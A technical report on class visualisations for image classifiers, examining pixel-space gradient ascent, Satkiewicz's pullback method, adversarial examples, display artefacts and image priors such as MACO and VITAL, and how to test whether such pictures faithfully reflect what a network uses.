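# Class visualisations from short gradient ascent on pixels, and how to test whether they are faithful

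## What a class visualisation is, and the two claims made for it

An image classifier computes a number for each of its classes ("ostrich", "church", "golf ball") from the pixels of a picture, and outputs the class whose number is highest. A class visualisation is a picture, computed from a trained classifier, of what that classifier associates with one of its classes. Researchers usually make one by changing the pixels of a starting image, step by step, to raise the number for the chosen class. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues described the technique in 2009. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

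Gradient ascent on its own tends to produce unreadable pictures. Researchers have found many ways to make them readable, but each raises the question of whether the readable part came from the network or from the added technique. *Tapping into the Black Box* (Satkiewicz, 2025) introduced the method that this report uses as its running example. The method changes the rule that carries the class score back to the pixels, and it produces recognisable class features after about five steps.

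### From a linear classifier to a deep network

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies every pixel value by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias:

s(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, and each class has its own w and b. The result s(x) is the class score, or logit, which the classifier computes before a further step turns the scores into probabilities. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the cat bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score is 437.9 and the ship score falls in between, so the answer is "dog".

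A class has one weight for each number in the image, so one can reshape w into an image and look at it. This image works as a template, and the more an input resembles it, as measured by the dot product, the higher the score. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017) describes a horse template that seems to have two heads, because the training photographs show horses facing both left and right and a linear classifier has only one template per class. Apart from the bias, the template completely describes how the classifier computes the horse score, even though no real horse looks like it.

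The input gradient extends this idea to other classifiers. It consists of the rate at which the score changes with each pixel, and it points in the direction that raises the score fastest. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w for every image.

A deep network stacks linear steps with a nonlinear operation between them. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces anything else with zero. One can treat it as a gate: ReLU(z) = g · z, with g = 1 when z is positive and g = 0 otherwise. Satkiewicz writes the whole class score in this form:

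s(x) = y · G_L(x) W_L … G_1(x) W_1 x

The W's are the trained weights of each layer, y holds the final weights for the class, and the G's indicate which gates are open. Only the gates depend on the image. With the gates fixed, the product reduces to one weight per pixel, so the network is a linear classifier at this image. For a ReLU network, these weights are the gradient.

A toy network with two input pixels shows the problem with the template idea. It scores the contrast between the pixels as s = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). On the image (0.6, 0.4), only the first gate is open and the gradient is (1, −1), so brightening the first pixel and darkening the second raises the score. On the image (0.4, 0.6), only the second gate is open and the gradient is reversed, (−1, 1). Each gradient is correct for its image, but neither is a picture of "contrast". In a network with many layers of gates,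 a slight change to a photograph can open some gates and shut others, so a gradient describes how the score changes only near the image where it was computed.

Simonyan and colleagues accept this limit and use the gradient at a given photograph as the w of a linear approximation that holds only near that photograph. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025), the later version of the pullback work, writes the network as f(x) = W(x)x, where W(x) is a linear map that varies with the input, and also covers layers other than ReLU. In some of those layers, such as attention, the gradient also contains terms for how W(x) changes. Satkiewicz and colleagues leave those terms out because they consider W(x) at the current input the closer analogue of a weight vector.

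### Ascent on pixels, and three kinds of picture

Gradient ascent on pixels repeats one update, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give as

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · (gradient of the score at x_t)

where ε is the step size. Training uses the same machinery, except that training changes the weights and ascent changes the image while the weights stay fixed. Each step needs a fresh gradient, since the last step may have flipped some gates.

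The result depends on the starting image. If the run starts from noise, or from the blank image that Simonyan and colleagues used, the result isn't tied to any photograph and shows how the network represents the class in general. They note that a single such image mixes different aspects of the class. The two-headed horse is a similar case.

When gradient ascent starts from a real photograph, it shows what would strengthen the target class in that photograph. The change it makes is called an accentuation, and can be displayed as the new image or as its difference from the original. The photograph need not contain the target class. Satkiewicz and colleagues push random ImageNet photographs towards "ostrich", and necks, eyes and beaks appear where there was no ostrich.

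An attribution map leaves the input image unchanged and gives each pixel a weight for one class score. Simonyan and colleagues use the size of the gradient at each pixel as the weight, taking the largest value across the three colour channels. A viewer who sees a bright patch over a bird's head learns that the pixels there affect the score, but not how they would have to change to raise it. Attribution and accentuation overlap, because Satkiewicz and colleagues also treat the total displacement of an ascent run as an attribution map and evaluate it with measures built for such maps.

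### Why the plain gradient looks like noise

Unaided ascent on an ordinary network usually doesn't produce a picture of the class. Nguyen and colleagues show a run that starts from random pixels and ends in high-frequency speckle, which the network classifies as "bell pepper". Ascent from a photograph typically produces an adversarial perturbation, a small change that alters the network's answer but means nothing to a person. In their example, the network classifies a barely altered photograph of a school bus as "ostrich".

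A linear model is enough to produce the effect, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out. Take a linear classifier for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and suppose that the weights have an average size of 0.01. Now shift every number by 0.007, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each shift adds a sliver to the score, and all the slivers have the same sign:

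0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 10.5

If the other class scores don't change, that rise multiplies the odds of the class by more than 35,000. The weight size is only an illustration, but Goodfellow and colleagues used this shift to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. For that network, it is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Shifts of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel. If all the weights were equally large, the typical change in score would be about 0.03.

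Not everyone accepts that high dimension causes adversarial examples. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that they exist when the class boundary lies close to the data, and supports this with images that have only two degrees of freedom. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers do not always suffer from them. The condition in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) helps to reconcile the two views. Small perturbations suffice when |w · x| is much smaller than the length of w, which depends on the classifier and the data as well as on the number of pixels. The sum above holds either way. The class score can rise a lot without any visible content appearing in the image, so a large rise alone doesn't show that a run has drawn anything.

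The pullback runs, however, can make changes easily large enough to see. Satkiewicz scales pixels to run from −1 to 1, takes steps of length 20 and keeps the total change within length 100, where length is the square root of the summed squared changes. At 224 × 224 pixels, a change of length 100 averages roughly 0.26 per colour value, compared with 0.007 in the example above. With the same settings, ordinary gradients produce patterns whose features Satkiewicz calls barely discernible.

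### Human-aligned and faithful

*Excitation Pullbacks*, the demonstration page for the method, makes two claims, neither of which implies the other: that the method "shows what the model really looks at", and that the features it amplifies "align surprisingly well with human perception". The first is that the pictures are faithful, meaning they show what the trained network uses to compute the class score. The second is that they are human-aligned, meaning they show features people recognise as belonging to the target class.

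Goodfellow and colleagues give a clear example of a picture that is faithful but not human-aligned. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. Because the model is linear, the signs of its weights, laid out as an image, are exactly the most damaging perturbation possible when no pixel may move by more than a set amount. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range along that pattern raised the error rate to 99%. Yet a person looking at the pattern would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

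Adebayo and colleagues report the opposite case in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed its attribution maps, some of which still looked much like the originals. One of these was Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the outline of a bird in a photograph stays visible in this map throughout the randomisation. The map is still recognisable as a bird even though a network with random weights has learned nothing about birds.

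So an unreadable picture isn't necessarily wrong. Satkiewicz thinks the noise in ordinary gradients hides the learned features, but the noise may instead be part of what the network learned. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* reports that a classifier can be trained only on adversarial examples made from another classifier, which would be hard to explain if the perturbations carried no information about the classes. If the noise is part of what the network learned, a method that cleans up the gradient may make the picture more human-aligned but less faithful to the network.

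A 2025 online discussion of Satkiewicz's paper was about this gap. One reader objected that the striking figure on the front page was weaker evidence than it seemed, because earlier saliency methods (attribution maps, in the terms used here) had also produced convincing pictures that proved misleading. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) supports this point, reporting that only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tried fully passed their checks. Satkiewicz replied that he had a theoretical argument for why the pictures should be faithful, and that he had produced them in five rudimentary steps with no regularisation, yet they were specific to both the photograph and the target class.

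### Where a recognisable picture can come from

How far the reply succeeds depends on what else could have put an ostrich's neck into the picture. There are five other possible causes, and they can act together.

- Learned class features. The network computes its ostrich score partly from long necks, and the run draws long necks. This is the only source that would make the picture faithful.
- An explicit regulariser, or image prior: any rule in the run that favours some images over others independently of the class score. Nguyen and colleagues survey blurring, penalties on extreme pixels and, at the far end, a second network trained to generate realistic images. With the last of these, the run can only find pictures that the generator is able to draw.
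- An implicit prior, which is a preference for certain images that comes from the architecture, the starting image or the backward rule and not from an explicit penalty. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gives an example in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*: with randomised weights its map changes a great deal, but it turns into a noisy edge detector and not into pure noise.
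- Structure copied from the starting image, like the bird's outline above. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same with a handwritten 3, which stayed visible in a Gradient × Input map even though the model had learned from randomised data. An accentuation shown as a new image contains the whole photograph. The difference image takes the photograph away but may still trace its edges.
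- The viewer's expectation. Someone who reads "ostrich" at the head of a column will look for a neck, and may find one in any pale curve. Coherence is a poor guard against this: *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) repeats the warning that a map resembling an edge detector can look coherent and have nothing to do with the decision.

The five-step result narrows this list. The run used no blur, smoothness penalty or generator. Its only explicit constraint was the cap on the total change, and the run with ordinary gradients had the same cap, photographs and networks. So none of these can explain by itself why one set of pictures is readable and the other is not. The two runs differ in the backward rule, which can introduce an implicit prior. The comparison doesn't show whether the altered rule uncovers features that the network uses or imposes a smoothness that people happen to like.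 It also doesn't rule out the influence of the viewer's expectation, since the first version of the paper judged its pictures by eye.

The theoretical argument would close the gap if it held. Satkiewicz proposes that a stable pattern of active paths through the network forms early in training, that the gates stay positively correlated with it from then on, and that the strengths of the signals arriving at the gates encode it. The network would then behave roughly like a linear model on top of a fixed transformation of the image, and the altered backward rule would approximately show that model's decision boundary. Earlier work on pruning networks makes the idea somewhat plausible. But the paper tests the hypothesis by its prediction that the pictures will look better, which they do. Using the hypothesis to argue that the pictures are faithful is therefore circular for a reader who doubts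 that looks are evidence of faithfulness.

The similar results across three architectures, and across a range of settings for the softened gates, are slightly stronger evidence. They make it unlikely that the results depend on a lucky choice of setting, though a prior built into the rule could also produce similar results across networks. In the later version, Satkiewicz and colleagues add numerical measures of faithfulness. They also concede that the field has no universally accepted way to evaluate explanations, and that the relation between measured faithfulness and what people find interpretable needs further study.

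## Setting up the ascent run

The basic ascent rule adds a multiple of the gradient to the image, so the image moves a long way where the score is steep and hardly at all where it is flat. Satkiewicz and colleagues fix the length of each step instead:

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · d_t / ‖d_t‖

Here d_t is the direction computed at the current image, ‖d_t‖ is its length, and α is the step length. In GradientAscent, d_t is the ordinary gradient of the class score. In PullbackAscent, it is the soft pullback, which replaces on/off gates with graded ones only in the backward pass. The result after K steps is the total displacement, x_K − x_0. The experimenter chooses everything else, and some of those choices can change the picture even when the network stays the same.

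### Which number to raise

The simplest objective is the class score s_c. A run can also climb the probability of the class, which classifiers usually compute with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Taking logarithms gives log p_c = s_c − log Σ_k exp(s_k). A third objective is the difference s_c − s_k between the scores of the target and one rival class, such as the class the network currently ranks first.

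The target class's probability can rise even if its score doesn't change. Suppose the target is "ostrich", and a photograph scores 6 for "church", 4 for "ostrich" and 1 for "golf ball", the only three classes. The ostrich probability is 12%. If a run erases enough of the steeple to lower the church score to 4, the ostrich probability rises to 49%, although nothing like an ostrich has appeared. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability.

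The gradient of the log-probability makes the role of the rivals explicit:

∇ log p_c = (1 − p_c) · (∇s_c − weighted average of ∇s_k over the rivals)

Each rival's weight is its share of the remaining probability. In the church example, "church" has 99% of it, so the run is in effect climbing the difference between ostrich and church. If another class overtakes church, the run starts pushing against that class instead. The gradient of p_c points the same way as the gradient of log p_c but is shorter by a factor of p_c. If all steps have the same fixed length, the gradient's length has no effect, and climbing p_c or log p_c gives the same run. Otherwise the length matters a lot, because a run on p_c barely moves while p_c is tiny, and both runs stall as p_c approaches 1.

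Srinivas and Fleuret, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic problem with the class score. Adding the same function g(x) to every class score leaves the network's probabilities unchanged on every image, because the factor exp(g(x)) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax, and so cancels. But it also adds ∇g to every class gradient, and g can be any smooth function.

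For example, the cat weights in the four-pixel linear classifier from the previous section were 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The third pixel of the example image has the value 24, so adding 5 to the third weight of every class raises the cat, dog and ship scores by 120 each, and the answer is still "dog" by the same margin. The cat template is now 0.2, −0.5, 5.1 and 2.0, so ascent on the cat score will mostly brighten the third pixel. The dog score's gradient at that pixel also rises by 5. The resulting picture is faithful in that the network does compute the cat score this way, but it is misleading about why the network prefers one class to another, because the added 5 doesn't affect that preference.

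Score differences remove the problem, because (s_c + g) − (s_k + g) = s_c − s_k. So does the log-probability, whose gradient is built from such differences. However, a picture made from a score difference mixes features added for the target with features removed from the rival. For example, a run on ostrich minus church may draw a neck or erase a steeple. Subtracting the average score of all classes is a compromise that cancels g without singling out a rival. The pullback method needs no changes for this, because Satkiewicz and colleagues define the pullback for any weighted combination of outputs. A weight of 1 on the target and −1 on a rival gives the pullback of the difference.

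The argument shows that a shared term could spoil a class-score picture, but not how large the term is in networks that people actually train. Satkiewicz and colleagues made a relevant measurement for another purpose. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they correlated the map for the true class with the map for a random other class. A large shared term would make the two maps similar. For ordinary gradients, the average correlation was about 0.05 or less in absolute value on all three of their networks, so a shared term probably doesn't dominate the gradient at a typical photograph, though individual photographs varied widely. For PullbackAscent, the averages were higher, at 0.21 on ResNet50, 0.14 on VGG11 and 0.12 on PVT. This may be because the method reuses visual features that several classes share, as they suggest, but a term common to all thousand classes would also raise the correlation.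 Repeating the runs with the average score subtracted would help to tell these explanations apart, since features that only some classes share would mostly survive the subtraction.

### The starting image, and what plain ascent draws

Gradient ascent can't change an image where the gradient is zero. In the two-pixel contrast network of the previous section, both gates are shut on the uniform image (0.5, 0.5), so a run that starts there stays there. A run from (0.51, 0.49) brightens the first pixel and a run from (0.49, 0.51) brightens the second, so a tiny difference in the starting image determines which of two opposite images the run produces.

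Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from the average ImageNet image and added a little random noise to break the symmetry. They used gradient ascent to raise the target class's softmax probability in AlexNet, a convolutional network, and stopped when it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable, and they called such images "fooling images".

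Nguyen and colleagues repeated, with small changes, an experiment in which Simonyan and colleagues had penalised large pixel values and obtained pictures with visible dog faces, fox ears and cup handles. Nguyen's group found that a penalty made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered confidence. They describe the images from earlier ascent work, including that of Erhan and colleagues in 2009, as having blurry features of the class without looking like anything in the training set.

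Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes to a population of images and keeps whichever image scores best for each class. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence across the thousand classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image with at least 99%. In a second version, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet therefore assigns high confidence to images far from any photograph whether or not the search uses gradients, so cleaning up the gradient will not by itself remove those images.

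The regular images from the second version also contain some features of their classes. The one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white. People can often see the connection once they know the label, though they would not have guessed it. Many of the images repeat one motif, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often dropped a little. This is decent evidence that the network uses the motif, and it comes from changing the image rather than from judging that it looks right. It also explains why an ascent picture may contain a dozen fox ears, since extra copies can raise the score and nothing in the score penalises them.

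AlexNet is now a very old network, and the version they used had a top-1 error of 42.6%. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested plain ascent much more recently on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG11, and a vision transformer, PVT. When started from photographs, the ascent usually produced noisy or adversarial-looking changes. This agrees with the older result, although two of the three designs are about ten years old.

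To quantify the noise, they altered each photograph slightly several times, repeated the run, and recorded the largest change in the displacement relative to its length. For GradientAscent, the average is between 1.22 and 1.27 on the three networks. Two displacements of equal length at right angles would give √2, or about 1.41, so a barely visible change to the photograph can send plain ascent in an almost unrelated direction. A single gradient scores between 0.90 and 1.03, so repeating the step makes the result less stable on this measure.

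### Step length, number of steps and clipping

With a fixed step length, each step moves the image by α however flat the score is, so the run can't settle at a maximum and stops only when the steps run out. GradientAscent and PullbackAscent therefore travel the same total distance, but they can end at different distances from the photograph. Five steps of length 20 end 100 from the photograph if they all point the same way, but only 20 × √5 ≈ 45 from it if they are at right angles to one another. If the direction keeps changing, the run ends closer to the photograph, which could explain some of the faintness of gradient runs.

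Adversarial attacks often use the sign of the gradient instead. Captum, a library for interpreting PyTorch models, adds α times the sign, so every colour value moves by the same amount. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, this step gives the largest predicted rise in the score. If the limit applies to the total length, the best step is the one Satkiewicz and colleagues use with ordinary gradients, which moves pixels with steep gradients much further than the rest.

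The predicted rise for a step of length α along the gradient is α‖∇s_c‖, which would be exact if the network stayed linear along the way. There is no reason to expect that for α = 20, because gates can flip during the step, and the score may rise by less than predicted or even fall. A rise is even less assured for a step along a soft pullback, which isn't the gradient of the score. The only way to know how the class score changed is to record it after every step. Satkiewicz and colleagues tabulate six measures, but none is the class score at the end of the run, so a reader can't tell from their tables whether PullbackAscent and GradientAscent raised the target score equally.

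Taking more steps in PullbackAscent makes the features of the target class more pronounced, but the other effects depend on the network. Focus measures how much of the map falls on the target class in a mosaic of several photographs. On ResNet50, it fell from 0.76 to 0.67 when the number of steps rose from two to ten. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the score changes a map predicts and the actual changes. Over the same range of steps, it hardly changed on ResNet50 but fell from 9.0 to 5.1 on VGG11. Computing time isn't the reason to keep runs short, since five steps on ten images took 0.42 seconds on ResNet50 with a consumer graphics card.

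The results for step length are more surprising. Cutting α from 20 to 5 on ResNet50 left Infidelity at 5.4 and improved Focus from 0.73 to 0.77. Infidelity got somewhat worse on VGG11, from 5.6 to 6.3, and on PVT, from 1.6 to 2.0. Satkiewicz and colleagues describe their choice of α = 20 and K = 5 as a compromise between staying close to the photograph, perceptual clarity and the measured scores, so they chose the settings partly by how the pictures looked.

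This matters for the comparison with GradientAscent, which ran with the same settings. The published sweeps of α and K cover only PullbackAscent. Because gradients are only locally accurate, GradientAscent may need shorter steps to produce its best images. That alone doesn't make the baseline unfair, because the AlexNet runs continued until the network gave the target class a probability near 1, and the images were still unrecognisable. But a sweep of step lengths for the ordinary gradient would take little compute and make the comparison more convincing.

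Clipping keeps the image displayable. Satkiewicz's *SemanticPullbacks* (2025), the method's demonstration program hosted on Hugging Face, applies two limits after each step. It first shrinks the total change to length 100 if it is longer, then clips every colour value to between −1 and 1. The algorithm in the paper doesn't limit the total change and clips only after the last step, if at all. Without clipping at each step, the network may receive impossible pixel values during the run, and a final clip can undo part of the rise in the score.

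Five steps of length 20 can move the image by at most 100, so the limit of 100 never takes effect. But the demonstration defaults to ten steps, and most of the accentuations printed in the paper also use ten. Under the paper's algorithm, those pictures can differ from the photograph by a distance of up to 200. The phrase "only a few steps" can refer to either five or ten steps.

### How large a short run is

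A change of length 100 has a root mean square of 0.26 per colour value (100 divided by the square root of 150,528). How visible that change is depends on the pixel scale.

Networks trained on ImageNet usually expect inputs normalised by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Albumentations, an image-processing library, lists the standard deviations as 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 of the full pixel range, which average 0.226. If the run works on such inputs, 0.26 corresponds to 0.26 × 0.226 × 255 ≈ 15 of the 255 grey levels. If pixel values instead run from −1 to 1, 0.26 is 13% of the range, or about 33 levels.

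The demonstration code uses the second scale, running the ascent on values from −1 to 1. A layer at the front of the network then converts them to ImageNet's scaling, so the figure of 33 levels applies. Satkiewicz and colleagues also rescale images to this range before their evaluation, which suggests the same figure for the paper, although its algorithm gives α = 20 without a unit.

Research on adversarial robustness uses much smaller changes. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet*, a tutorial for a security-testing library, limits the change to a length of 5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An example in the documentation of Torchattacks, a library of attacks, limits the change in each colour value to 8 grey levels. The table converts these limits to one scale for images of 224 × 224 pixels.

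| Run | Greatest length, pixels from 0 to 1 | Root mean square change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| SecML tutorial | 5 | 3 |
| Torchattacks example | 12 | 8 |
| Five pullback steps, α = 5 | 12.5 | 8 |
| Five pullback steps, α = 20 | 50 | 33 |
| Ten pullback steps, α = 20, no limit | 100 | 66 |

The default five-step run thus has ten times the length that the SecML tutorial allows. The two are comparable because the demonstration's ascent routine is itself a modified attack, built on the Torchattacks library. A budget of 33 levels is easily enough to paint a neck across a photograph, so the small number of steps is no evidence that the ostrich was nearly there already. The row for α = 5 would be a useful middle case because its scores on ResNet50 are as good as the default's and its changes are of a size that robustness researchers also study.

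### Displaying the result

A difference image has positive and negative values, often small ones, but a screen displays values from 0 to 255. The Hugging Face demonstration therefore stretches each image separately, so that its lowest value becomes black and its highest becomes white. Suppose a faint run changes pixels by between −0.02 and 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1. Those changes span about 6 grey levels, and stretching multiplies them by about 40. A strong run with changes between −0.5 and 0.5 spans about 128 levels, and stretching multiplies them by about 2. Both images then have full contrast on the screen, so a viewer can't tell that the first change was invisible in the photograph and the second was obvious.

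Stretching also moves the zero point, so pixels that did not change appear as grey level 102 in the faint run and 128 in the strong one. Because the extremes set the scale, a few outlying pixels can squeeze everything else into a narrow band of grey. Stretching can therefore hide a faint pattern in one panel even though it exaggerates one in another. This could count against GradientAscent if its noise contains isolated spikes, since they would make any weak structure harder to see.

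Clipping alone can leave traces of the photograph in the difference image, even after subtraction. For example, if a run adds random noise of +0.26 or −0.26 to every value of a photograph with a pure white sky, clipping removes the upward changes in the sky. Half of the values there stay the same and the other half darken, for an average change of −0.13. In the mid-grey parts of the photograph, the average change is zero. The difference image therefore shows the skyline as the edge of a darker region, even though the run added only noise. Satkiewicz and colleagues compute their displayed differences after clipping, so this effect can appear in their pictures wherever a photograph is close to black or white.

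The order of the panels can add to the impression. A plotting helper in the Hugging Face code puts each original photograph at the start of a row of difference images and stretches them all by default. Someone who has just seen a photograph of a church will more easily find its outline in the next panel, and may then take a strengthened outline for a feature of the target class.

A fairer display would multiply the difference by the same factor in every panel, state that factor, and show zero change as mid-grey. The altered photograph should appear beside the difference, without its pixel values rescaled. Another panel could serve as a control by showing random noise of the same length as the difference, put through the same clipping and display. Any outline visible in the control came from the photograph.

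### What a report must state

The paper and the demonstration share a method and a step length, yet they differ in several settings that affect the picture.

| Setting | Satkiewicz and colleagues | Hugging Face demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Class score | Class score; code includes a log-probability option |
| Starting image | ImageNet photographs, some from a ten-class subset | Photographs from the same subset, or the user's own |
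| Pixel scale | −1 to 1 for evaluation | −1 to 1 |
| Step | Length 20, normalised | Length 20, normalised |
| Number of steps | 5 for measurements, 10 for most accentuations | 10 by default |
| Limit on total change | None in the algorithm | Length 100 |
| Clipping | Optional, after the last step | After every step |
| Difference image | Computed after clipping | Computed after clipping, then stretched separately |

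A report on an ascent run should give every row of this table, along with the exact network and weights and the rule for the backward pass. It should also give the target's score and probability before and after the run, the length of the final change, and the multiplier used for display. If the run started from noise, readers need the random seed or several runs with different seeds. If it started from photographs, they need to know how the experimenter picked them and how many runs produced nothing recognisable.

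## Choosing a regulariser and knowing what it adds

Neither GradientAscent nor PullbackAscent contains a rule that favours natural-looking images over static. Most published class visualisations do contain one. In the simplest case it is a penalty, and the run climbs

s_c(x) − λ · R(x)

where R(x) is high for the kind of image the experimenter wants to avoid, and λ sets how much that counts. Other rules alter the image between steps, change the coordinates in which the run moves, or add a second network.

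*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) describes a trade-off between readable images and images that reflect the classifier. With a weak regulariser, the classifier largely determines the image, but on large modern networks the result is often unreadable. A trained image generator produces realistic images, but then nobody can separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's. The methods in between can be ordered by how much of a photograph each could produce without the classifier.

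### Penalties, filters and random shifts

L2 decay penalises the sum of squared pixel values, with zero as mid-grey. It removes extreme colours and adds almost nothing except greyness, but it does little about noise. For a linear classifier, w · x − λ‖x‖² is highest at x = w/(2λ), which is the class template w at a different contrast. Raising λ therefore fades the noise and the rest of the template equally. In a deep network, a change of contrast can also switch gates on or off, so the pattern itself may change.

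After every step, blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ along a row, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel vanishes after one blur. A wave 8 pixels long keeps 85% of its height after one blur but only 21% after ten, while a wave 32 pixels long still has 91% after ten. Blurring therefore removes speckle and favours soft blobs. Fel and colleagues object that it also suppresses genuine edges. One remedy is a bilateral filter, which averages only neighbours of similar colour. Another is to smooth the gradient instead of the image, so that fine detail can still build up if the gradient favours it at every step.

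Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|

A single pixel brighter than a flat background by h adds 4h to the penalty. A 20 × 20 square of such pixels adds 80h, or only 0.2h per pixel. The penalty therefore removes isolated specks but allows a sharp border around a large region. It can add flat patches with clean outlines, and it discourages real texture such as fur.

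With random shifts and scalings, gradient ascent raises the average score over many slightly moved or resized copies of the image, rather than the score of a single image. Noise that raises the score only when every pixel is exactly in place then no longer helps. If the network were linear, shifting by −1, 0 and 1 pixels with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ would blur the gradient with exactly the weights used above. In a real network the gates change with each shift, so the equivalence is only approximate, but the method is still partly a smoothing rule.

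### Moving in frequencies instead of pixels

One can also write an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran the ascent on the coefficients of the waves, z, rather than on pixels. Fel and colleagues write the resulting image as

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels and the weights w boost the low frequencies. A plain gradient step multiplies each frequency by its weight twice, once on the way from pixels to z and once on the way back. If w falls as 1/f, a wave that crosses the image once moves 10,000 times as far as one that crosses it 100 times, given equal gradients.

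The method doesn't rule out any image, but it makes smooth changes fast and fine ones slow. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) adds that the new coordinates may also change the basins of attraction, which determine the final image a given start leads to. The preference for smooth changes can therefore last beyond the early steps.

For deep networks this boost may be too weak. Fel and colleagues made such pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, and the pictures' average spectrum had far more high-frequency energy than that of photographs. Olah's group also combined the boost with at least a dozen random transformations to make it work on the older VGG networks.

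Fel's group proposed a stricter rule, MACO, which fixes every magnitude and lets the run change only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

Here r is the average magnitude at each frequency over a large set of photographs such as ImageNet. Fixing the magnitudes is motivated by experiments suggesting that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise, and has no λ to tune, so Fel and colleagues describe it as removing the need for explicit regularisation. In the terms used here, it is a strict image prior because it forbids most images. It prevents high-frequency noise from dominating, but it also prevents a nearly blank picture. The magnitudes alone determine an image's total contrast, so a MACO picture has the contrast of a photograph even if the network has learned nothing about the class.

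### Rules that carry the content of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) uses much more information from photographs than an average spectrum, which contains no object parts such as beaks or wheels. It changes an image until the network's inner layers respond to it much as they respond to 50 random training photographs of the class, and it doesn't maximise the class score.

VITAL compares the picture's responses with those of the photographs one channel at a time, a channel being one feature detector applied at every position of the image. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its sorted responses to the photographs average 0, 0, 1 and 7. A picture that repeats the feature everywhere might give 6, 6, 6 and 6. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the two sorted lists, here (36 + 36 + 25 + 1)/4 = 24.5. Responses of 0, 0, 1 and 7 in any order would give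 a penalty of zero. The penalty is summed over channels and layers, and it discourages repeated features such as the dozen fox ears that plain ascent tends to draw. Small L2 and total variation penalties reduce the remaining artefacts.

Sorting discards position, so the method controls how often a feature appears but doesn't directly control where it appears. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic structure in a visualisation of a Persian cat, and difficulty with complex scenes such as ambulances.

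The supplement by Görgün and colleagues also shows how much the reference photographs contribute. When the photographs did not share a class, the pictures lost coherence. When the set was contaminated with 20 images from outside the class, the share of pictures recognised by a separate network, CLIP, fell from 67% to 47%. The classifier under study still assigned 99.9% of them to the target class, so its output is a poor way to detect out-of-class material in the prior.

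The clearest example of added content is VITAL's visualisation of the class "agaric", which normally shows a whole mushroom. When Görgün and colleagues weighted the features by their relevance to the class score, as estimated by an attribution method, the picture kept the cap and the spore colour but lost the stem. They present this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. If the relevance estimates are right, the stem appears in the normal picture because photographs of mushrooms have stems, which makes that picture more recognisable but less faithful.

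At the strong end stand trained generators, such as the one that Nguyen and colleagues surveyed. A diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time, can act as a prior too. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, change the noise estimate at each step t:

new estimate = ε(x_t, t) + λ_t · ∇E(x̂₀)

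The term ε is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, x̂₀ is its current estimate of the finished image, and E is low when the target neuron responds strongly. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, so it could generate a convincing bird without guidance.

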